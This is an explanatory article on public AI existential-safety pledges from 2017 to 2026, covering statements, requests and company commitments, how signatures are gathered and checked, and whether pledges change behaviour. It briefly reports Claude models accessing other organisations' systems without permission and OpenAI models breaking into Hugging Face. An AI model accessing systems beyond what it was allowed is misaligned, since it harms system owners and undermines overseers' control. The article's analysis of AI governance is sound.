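# Existential safety pledges by AI researchers and companies: what they promise and whether they change behaviour

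## What counts as an existential safety pledge

Existential safety means preventing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People could survive a loss of control, but they would no longer decide what happens to them and could not get that power back. An existential safety pledge is a public text about these dangers that researchers, employees or companies sign without being legally required to. A few appeared in 2017 and 2018. Since 2023 at least one prominent new pledge has appeared every year, and by November 2026 a US president and several governments had signed alongside AI executives. It is still disputed whether signing changes how people and companies behave.

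Researchers who take the danger seriously point out that developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line, and nobody can yet guarantee that a trained system will pursue what its makers intended. A system with slightly wrong aims is a nuisance while people can correct it, but one that was better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might be able to prevent the correction. Charlotte Siegmann, who co-founded KIRA, a think tank on AI risk, also listed misuse, competition, ignorance and carelessness as worries, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. Doubters reply that nobody has built a system with such powers, that current methods may never lead to one, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Some also suspect that the warnings are a marketing ploy, a possibility raised in the headline of the Los Angeles Times'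 *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, delegates heard from the opening address onward that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has since reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Those cases are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but people still disagree about whether a stronger model could take control permanently.

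### Statements, requests and commitments

Signed texts differ a great deal in what a signatory has to do afterwards, and most confusion about pledges comes from ignoring this.

A **statement** asserts a belief or a priority but does not commit the signatory to do anything. The model case is the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023 that leading scientists and laboratory heads had declared the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. On the statement's web page, the organisers say they want to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", so that worried experts learn that others are worried too, and that they all know this about each other.

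A **request** asks someone else to act, usually a government. In *Red Lines*, published in September 2025, signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited AI behaviours and uses. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, counted more than 200 scientists and politicians supporting it, several of them current or former staff of Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu. A laboratory employee can sign such a text without changing their own work. If governments miss the deadline, the request has failed, but no signatory has broken a promise.

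In a **commitment**, the signatory promises to do something or refrain from doing something itself, and only a commitment can be kept or broken. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most capable models and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

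Many commitments take effect only if a certain condition is met. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it instead if that rival came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Such a promise can go unused for years because the condition is never met, or because the company, which judges whether it has been met, decides that it has not.

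Journalists use "pledge" mostly for commitments. Torres, in *Biden's Magnificent Seven*, put the word in a headline about the promises that seven companies made at the White House in 2023, and ETCentric did the same for Seoul. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* uses "AI standards pledge" for the declaration that companies and governments signed in Paris in November 2026. For statements and requests, reporters prefer "letter", "statement" or "call", and they use these words interchangeably. The Decoder called the extinction text both a statement and a letter. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* mixes the terms in the same way for an October 2025 text in which more than 700 people sought a prohibition on AI that can outsmart humans, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to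 superintelligence quest* (2025). Using "pledge" for all three kinds is therefore somewhat broader than newspaper usage. A reader who hears that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a pledge about extinction may well conclude that he promised to do something about it, although the statement he signed contained no promise.

Titles also mislead. The October 2025 text is titled a "statement", but it is a request, because its signatories want a ban that only governments could enforce. The Paris document is titled a "call" but contains commitments.

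### The main texts from 2017 to 2026

| Date | Text | Kind | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Statement | Researchers endorse 23 principles, among them that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety |
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | Includes a conditional commitment | OpenAI promises to assist a safety-minded rival that nears human-level AI first |
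| March 2023 | Pause letter | Request | Elon Musk and many others ask for a six-month pause in AI development |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Statement | Scientists and executives rank extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Commitment | Seven companies promise security testing, watermarks and other safeguards |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Commitment, partly conditional | Sixteen companies promise to publish how they measure risk, and to hold back models they cannot make safe enough |
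| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Request | Signatories seek a ban until the technology is safe and controllable and the public agrees |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Request | Laboratory leaders and others ask Washington to help prepare a coordinated slowdown |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Commitment | Six companies agree to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
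| November 2026 | Paris Call | Commitment | Companies and governments agree on independent testing, incident warnings and the means to shut systems down |

All four of the commitments that several companies made together came out of meetings that governments convened. Two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, organised several of the best-known statements and requests. "Pacing the Frontier" is unusual because some of its signatories have a large say in how fast their own companies move. According to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 29 2026* (2026), a company blog, they include two Anthropic cofounders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even so, they signed a request. They want the US government to support an international mechanism for pacing (deliberately slowing the improvement of the strongest models so that safety work can keep up), and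 they do not ask for an immediate pause.

None of the company commitments in the table created a legal duty. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) noted that regulators would not enforce the promises of July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The accord of September 2026 is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Global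 News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the Paris Call as non-binding too.

The texts also vary in how much of their content concerns existential safety. The extinction statement is entirely about it. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed that evaluators should look at scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, as well as cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a report by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color on the French presidency's account. The White House commitments of 2023 included a promise to watermark AI-made images as well as promises about dangerous capabilities. Watermarks do nothing to prevent extinction, and a company could honour several clauses of a mixed text like this one without doing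 anything about existential safety.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

Most company commitments depend on three technical terms.

A *model* is the trained program inside an AI product such as a chatbot. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the systems that qualify change every year. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the White House commitments of 2023 applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. The commitments therefore covered nothing that the seven companies were already selling when they signed. The wording also means a company can claim that a new release is only a modest variation on an existing model and does not count as a frontier model.

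A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which the policy requires a stated response. For example, a framework might set a threshold at the ability to guide a person with no scientific training through making a dangerous virus. The company would test the model for that ability and, if it found it, would have to put stated protections in place before release, such as filters that block the relevant answers and stronger defences against theft of the model. A higher threshold might require the company to stop training altogether. The Seoul promise to publish how each signatory would measure risk was, in practice, a promise to write a safety framework.

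A company usually sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the framework. Its promise to follow the framework is therefore only as strict as the current version.

### Was a promise made, was it kept, and was it the reason?

In March, a hypothetical company called Halden signs a statement that includes the sentence "We will have outside experts test every new frontier model before release." In June, it gives a new model to an outside laboratory for three weeks and then releases it. Halden's press office says the pledge is working, but that may not be true.

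Halden certainly made a promise. It named an act (testing by outsiders), an object (every new frontier model) and a deadline (before release). Had it signed a sentence about how important outside testing is, there would be nothing to check. With real texts even this first step takes some care. After the Paris meeting, President Macron wrote that he and his partners had secured commitments "from everyone", as NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reported. ABC Color listed the US treasury secretary among those who took part. But the United States did not sign, according to BetaKit, and neither did China, Google or Meta. (Google and Meta had both signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so a company's willingness to sign one text is a poor guide to the next.)

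Outsiders may not have the facts they need to judge whether Halden kept its promise. They may not know whether the laboratory saw the final model or an earlier version, or whether Halden had released another model in April without tests on the ground that it wasn't a frontier model. Vaguer wording in the pledge makes it easier for the company to claim that it kept its promise.

Suppose Halden did keep its word. Whether it did so because of the pledge depends on the counterfactual, meaning what Halden would have done without the pledge. Perhaps it had already been sending its models to the same laboratory for two years because its largest customer, a bank, insists on seeing the results. Then the June tests would have happened anyway, and the pledge changed nothing. But the pledge would have changed Halden's behaviour if the board had decided in February to drop outside testing to beat a rival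 to market, then reversed that decision in March because the company had just signed.

A broken promise can still change behaviour. If Halden promised three weeks of tests, had privately planned none, and then allowed one week, it broke its promise, but the pledge still led to a week of testing.

When seven AI companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, The Boston Globe noted that, according to experts, the companies' existing practices already reflected them. If the experts were right, even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour.

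Outsiders rarely see board minutes, so they have to rely on indirect signs. They can ask whether behaviour changed soon after the signature, whether companies that signed acted differently from similar companies that did not, and whether the signatory had to give anything up to keep the promise. Each of these signs can mislead. The comparison between signatories and others is probably the most misleading, because a company that already takes safety seriously gives up less by signing, and its later good conduct may reflect the attitude it already had.

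Statements and requests make no promise, so the question of whether it was kept does not arise. We can still ask, more loosely, whether they changed behaviour. For example, an executive who signs the extinction statement might afterwards spend more on safety research, or a minister who reads the list of names might take up the subject. An executive who signs it and then speeds up development could be accused of inconsistency, but not of breaking a promise.

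## What researchers and employees sign

Since 2023, researchers, laboratory employees and public figures have signed four well-known texts on existential safety, none of which obliges signatories to change their own work. By contrast, thousands of people and more than 160 organisations promised in 2018 to have nothing to do with weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. That pledge concerns weapons rather than extinction, but it shows what a personal promise about dangerous work looks like and what happened when keeping it meant giving something up.

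| Text | Who is to act | What they are to do | By when | What would be a breach by a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories, or else governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately | Nothing |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | No date | Nothing |
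| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular, though only governments could do it | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | No date | Nothing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing | No date | Nothing |
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | The signatories, alongside governments | Take no part in lethal autonomous weapons and give them no support | From signing | Working on such weapons or supporting them |

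### Six months without a yardstick

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, contains the most precise request of the four recent texts. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

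Compliance would still have been hard to judge, because a laboratory cannot know exactly how powerful a system will be before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing all runs above some threshold, but did not propose a figure. The pause also had to include "all key actors", so a laboratory that carried on could argue that the signatories had not asked it to pause without its rivals. The organisers believed that the laboratories would themselves like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep going, but the laboratories made no such commitment. By September the organisers had moved on to calling for regulation, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*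 (2023).

Signatories also tried to hold OpenAI to its statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "That point is now". OpenAI had never given a date, so it could disagree without contradicting its statement.

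The organisers said that very few developers could train such systems, so most of the about 30,000 signatories had nothing to pause. Any signatories who worked for those developers made no promise to stop.

### A priority for nobody in particular

The 22-word extinction statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It names no person or institution, so signatories can correctly read it in different ways. One could conclude that governments should regulate AI companies, and another that the companies should slow down. A third, who runs an AI company, could conclude that the company should hurry so that a careful developer reaches the most powerful systems first.

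The comparison does not settle what "priority" means either, because governments deal with nuclear weapons and pandemics in very different ways. They use treaties and inspections for the first, and health agencies and vaccine research for the second. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was a little more definite in the center's press release. He said that industry and governments both had to confront the danger from AI, with the same level of effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. However, signatories signed only the sentence, not the press release.

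### From a ban to a request for tools

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It is much stronger than the extinction statement because signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

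Signatories did not specify who would impose the ban, when it would start, or who would certify the consensus. It is also unclear what counts as developing superintelligence. Several companies have said superintelligence is their goal, so the ban could be read strictly to cover every new model they train on the way there, or leniently to cover only the final step, which people might not recognise until a company has taken it.

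Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. On his reading, a developer that took such measures could presumably go ahead, but read literally, the statement would also require it to wait until most scientists and the public agreed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions, religious groups and campaigners endorsed, has a nearly identical clause. However, its text, as reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, requires consensus only that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, while the 2025 statement requires consensus that it "will" be. The difference matters because scientists might agree that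 a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence altogether. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Poll answers depend a lot on the wording of the question, but these suggest that the US public does not give the support for building superintelligence that the signatories asked for. The bill would also give someone the power to enforce a ban, which the statement does not.

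In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them. The government could meet this request by funding research into how one country might verify what another is doing in its data centres, while the companies continued to develop models at full speed. Some coverage overstated the request. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* described it as a call for the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

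Some signatories, such as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, could act themselves as well as ask government to act. They turned to government because every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That pressure is a good reason not to promise to slow down alone, but a weaker reason for leaving out a conditional commitment, such as a promise to slow down if named rivals did the same. Such a promise would have required nothing of a company until its rivals agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came close to this when he commented that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

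One possible explanation is competition law. Sam Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview the same day that the industry might have to pace development and would need to do so without seeming to collude, according to The Straits Times. He made no commitment on OpenAI's behalf in those remarks.

### Why short, vague texts attract senior people

Organisers who write a demanding text tend to lose the signatories they most want. In May 2023, TIME compared the pause letter with the extinction statement. Elon Musk and other well-known figures signed the pause letter, but the most powerful people at the leading AI companies did not, and many critics thought its proposal implausible. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which came out two months after the letter. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed it, but nobody from Meta did.

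Vagueness is only part of the explanation. It does not reliably attract more signatories, since the pause letter, which anyone could sign online, collected tens of thousands of names, while the vaguer extinction statement had hundreds at its launch. "Pacing the Frontier" is also more definite than the extinction statement but still attracted very senior people. Senior people seem to avoid texts that would soon require their own company to give something up. The laboratories would have lost six months of training under the pause letter. The extinction statement required nothing of them, and "Pacing the Frontier" gave the work to the government. This pattern comes from a handful of texts that different organisers published at different times, so it is suggestive at best.

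The argument for short statements is that they let people say something they would otherwise keep to themselves. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its statement that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that a succinct statement was meant to overcome this. A researcher who warns of extinction on their own may look like a crank or a disloyal employee, but signing the same sentence as their chief executive is much less risky. A short statement is also easier to agree on, because every extra clause gives somebody a reason to refuse. The pause letter ran to several paragraphs, including questions about whether to automate away all jobs, and the Future of Life Institute soon had to explain why some signatories were qualifying their support.

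The defence that a joint statement gives its signatories cover was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now. By September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reported, and he still worked there. But Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that many colleagues in the industry held such fears privately. If he was right, some people still need the cover of a joint statement.

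Critics object that a signature reveals little about the signatory if it requires no sacrifice. An executive who is deeply worried about extinction can sign the statement, but so can one who thinks it will make the company's products sound impressive, which is roughly the suspicion in the Los Angeles Times headline about a marketing ploy. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart from the signature alone. A promise that required a sacrifice would separate them better, because the second executive would be less willing to make it. This objection is compatible with the defence, since a signature can make extinction easier to discuss in public even if it is poor evidence of what the signatory will do.

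### The 2018 weapons pledge

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) also began by asking governments for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because such laws did not yet exist, its signatories pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) instead responded to a lack of tools for pacing by asking the government for help.

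DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that some signatories had earlier signed letters asking the United Nations to consider regulation, and that the pledge was their first personal promise. Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) announced that Google DeepMind had signed as an organisation and its head, Demis Hassabis, as an individual. Musk, Russell and Anca Dragan, then a Berkeley researcher, also signed. Dragan has since signed the extinction statement and, as a Google vice president, "Pacing the Frontier", so the same person sometimes signs both requests and promises.

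Conn's announcement also defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, target and kill a person without any human making the final decision. This excludes drones that people control and systems that only defend against other weapons. The announcement did not define "support", the word people later disputed.

DeepMind had to give up little to make the promise in 2018. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the company already ruled out military use of its technology. Google also published its own AI principles in 2018. Its list of "AI applications we will not pursue" included weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. Turner says these principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year.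 If so, they are a rare case of a promise that visibly changed what a company did.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). When asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, later told an interviewer, "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed harms. He was partly right, since the 2018 list did include such a test for technologies likely to cause overall harm. But the list also excluded weapons outright, and Google dropped that exclusion while keeping the test.

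The change to Google's principles did not cancel the 2018 pledge, which was a separate promise. The harder test came in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's decisions. Legal experts think the safeguards carry no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

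Turner thinks the deal appears to break the pledge. In his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that Google is building the best AI it can, is supplying it to a military that wants autonomous weapons, and has signed away its ability to restrict how that military uses it. He considers the objection that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Turner is not a neutral witness, because he campaigned against the deal from inside the company. He admits that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations, but they can check the wording of the pledge, which is public.

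Google can show restraint without a published rule. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, though Google officially blamed a lack of resources. The company had deleted its weapons principle a year earlier. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) also reports that a Google spokesperson said AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

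Turner's argument about what the signatories meant is more convincing. A promise not to support a weapon achieves little if it lets signatories sell the parts to any buyer who does not say what they are for. But the public cannot establish a clear breach without knowing whether Gemini helps run a weapon that kills without a human decision, and that information would be classified.

In this case, the 2018 signatures on the pledge were a poor guide to which companies would refuse the Pentagon's terms. DeepMind signed, but its parent company, Google, made the deal. Musk also signed, and xAI, which he founded, has a similar agreement with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, refused such terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and telling the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

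### Refusing the work

Since 2025, no sizeable group of AI researchers appears to have made a comparable promise about frontier models, such as refusing certain kinds of projects or resigning if their employer broke a stated limit. A small or private agreement could have gone unnoticed. A few individuals have left their jobs and explained why, but they acted separately and had not promised beforehand to leave.

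Google's employees could have made such a promise in April 2026, when more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). But this letter, too, only made a request, to an employer rather than a government. Google signed the military contract the same day.

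Turner tried to arrange something closer to a conditional commitment. He hoped Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signatory of the 2018 pledge, would threaten to leave, and several senior employees had signalled that they would take a stand if Dean did. Dean had publicly opposed the use of AI in autonomous weapons and had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never made the threat. The pledge does not specify whether signatories must resign if their employer sells a general-purpose model to the military. Turner accepts that a signatory could stay honestly by publicly explaining how staying fits the pledge, or by openly giving it up.

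Turner says he did not try to recruit a larger group of senior people to quit together because Google could have offered some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would have doubted that the plan could work, and none could have been sure how committed the rest had been in the first place. He therefore relied on one person whom Google could not easily replace.

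## How signatures are gathered, checked and used

Few people want to be the first to sign an open letter, so organisers usually collect the first signatures in private. Alex Turner faced a more severe version of this problem at Google.

### From a private draft to a public total

Organisers typically show a draft to a few well-known people and may change the wording to win their support. They publish the final version with those names attached, open a form for others to sign, check the new signatures and keep a running total on the page.

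"Pacing the Frontier" roughly followed this pattern. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees were passing the letter around before it went public on 28 July 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's staff therefore signed, as individuals, a text that their employer had influenced and then publicly endorsed.

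The *Pacing the Frontier* website showed the total number of signatories in its heading, followed by twenty names, most of them founders, chief scientists or other executives. Visitors had to click a button to see the rest. An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" said that they had signed with their real name, but that the organisers thought the pseudonym would be "cooler".

Reports of the letter give different totals because the list kept growing. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from late on launch day has 1,134 names, matching the headline of Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The website later showed 1,171. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gave 1,224 the next day, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* gave 1,293. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.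 About 86% of those names were there by the end of launch day, so the private circulation and first few hours brought in far more signatures than the days of publicity that followed.

### False names and how organisers catch them

When the Future of Life Institute launched the pause letter in March 2023, anyone could sign it online. The published list soon included false signatures in the names of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said publicly that he disagreed with the letter. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could catch up with the checks.

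The Future of Life Institute says on its website that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. It says it labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed.

The extra step matters because an email check proves only that somebody controls an address, and a prankster can open an account in a famous person's name. A work address is better evidence, and the Center for AI Safety asked signatories of its extinction statement to confirm theirs. Some genuine signatories overlooked the confirmation email at first, and the organisers still had to investigate a few doubtful addresses. They also published only the names of people they considered notable enough, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. This meant giving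 up a large signature count, but it left them with fewer names to check.

Anonymity lets people sign who would otherwise be afraid to, but it makes their signatures harder for outsiders to judge. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" (24%) appeared only as "Anonymous" with an employer. The organisers had checked the identities of all 1,134 signatories, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Readers have to trust that check, and they can't tell whether an anonymous signatory works on training models or in sales.

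### A numerator without a denominator

Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the launch-day signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Those four companies account for 98% of the list. To compare them fairly, we also need to know how many people each employs. Andrew Trask, a computer scientist whose figures thezvi reproduced, divided slightly later counts by the number of staff on LinkedIn:

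| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 employees signed, or about one in ten (9.8%). They supplied half of the signatures in the table, although Anthropic employs only about a fifth of the three companies' combined workforce. The phrase "more than 1,000 AI workers" omits that the signatories came disproportionately from one company and that about 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed.

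The share of staff who signed can vary a lot with the choice of denominator. The figure of 10,219 seems to cover only DeepMind, although some of the Google signatories work elsewhere in the company, including a security executive at Google Cloud. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs more than 180,000 people, and 199 signatures would be about 0.1% of them. But most of Alphabet's staff have nothing to do with frontier models, so that figure is probably less useful than Trask's. The ideal denominator would be the number of people who saw the letter and could have signed it, but nobody has published that number.

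It is also hard to tell how senior the signatories are. Besides the executives, they include recruiters, account executives and a content producer, so Huxiu's summary wrongly called them all AI researchers. Hundreds give their title as "Member of Technical Staff", which Anthropic and OpenAI use for both junior and senior people. In thezvi's view, the organisers concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. That is plausible given who is at the top of the list, but calculating a share would require an agreed list of the biggest names.

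The letter records only signatures, so even an exact count of employees would not be enough to work out how many agree with it. People who did not sign may disagree, but they may also have been on holiday, disliked the wording or worried about their manager. Anthropic's 9.8% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of staff who were willing to sign, not as an estimate of how many are concerned.

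Willingness to sign also depends on the employer. At Anthropic, the chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter, so signing was safe for employees and perhaps even expected. According to Huxiu, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published a post on the same day arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation were more dangerous. A Meta employee's signature is therefore probably better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's, although far fewer Meta employees signed.

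An open letter doesn't record how many people disagree with it, so measuring how common an opinion is requires a survey of people chosen without regard to that opinion. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But when asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and about 38% chose a faster one.

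People who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the survey could be biased too. It also dates from late 2023 and covers published authors, many of whom work at universities. It does not show what laboratory staff thought in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Still, it suggests that many researchers can take the risk of extinction seriously without most of them wanting to slow down.

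### What signatories meant by signing

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories listed on the pause letter and asked those who agreed to talk why they had signed. Relatively few were mainly worried that AI would soon threaten humanity. Many were more troubled by how fast companies such as Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were competing. Many also doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much, and signed to draw attention to the problem.

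These interviews are a good reason not to assume that the pause letter's tens of thousands of signatories all expected extinction, or even a pause. Early signatories who agreed to an interview may differ from the thousands who signed later, so the exact mix of motives across the whole list is unknown.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" count equally towards its total, although they disagreed with one another about the pace of AI development. On launch day, 70 of them had left public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.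 Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather see it planned than improvised in a crisis.

Good drafting partly explains this range. thezvi, who supports the letter, credits three choices: the organisers asked for preparation rather than immediate action, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out the full existential threat. These choices attracted more signatories but made each signature less informative about the signer's views.

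A long list shows that concern exists inside the companies, and that it extends to people who build the models as well as those who study their safety. For example, Nicholas Joseph signed as Anthropic's head of pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. But we cannot tell from his signature whether he would ever slow that work down. Nobody could have predicted from the list in July that Jacob Coxon and Robert O'Callahan, who were both on it at launch, would resign from Anthropic and Google. Most of the other signatories appear to have carried on.

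### Common knowledge and cascades

The best argument for collecting signatures is that a public list lets people see who shares their concerns, which is useful even if the total is a poor survey of opinion. Suppose everyone in a department privately thinks AI development is going too fast but assumes the others are comfortable with it. Nobody speaks up, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. An anonymous poll would show them that many colleagues agree, but a public list of names would also show who agrees, and everyone would know that everyone else had seen it. The Center for AI Safety hoped to create this "common knowledge" in 2023.

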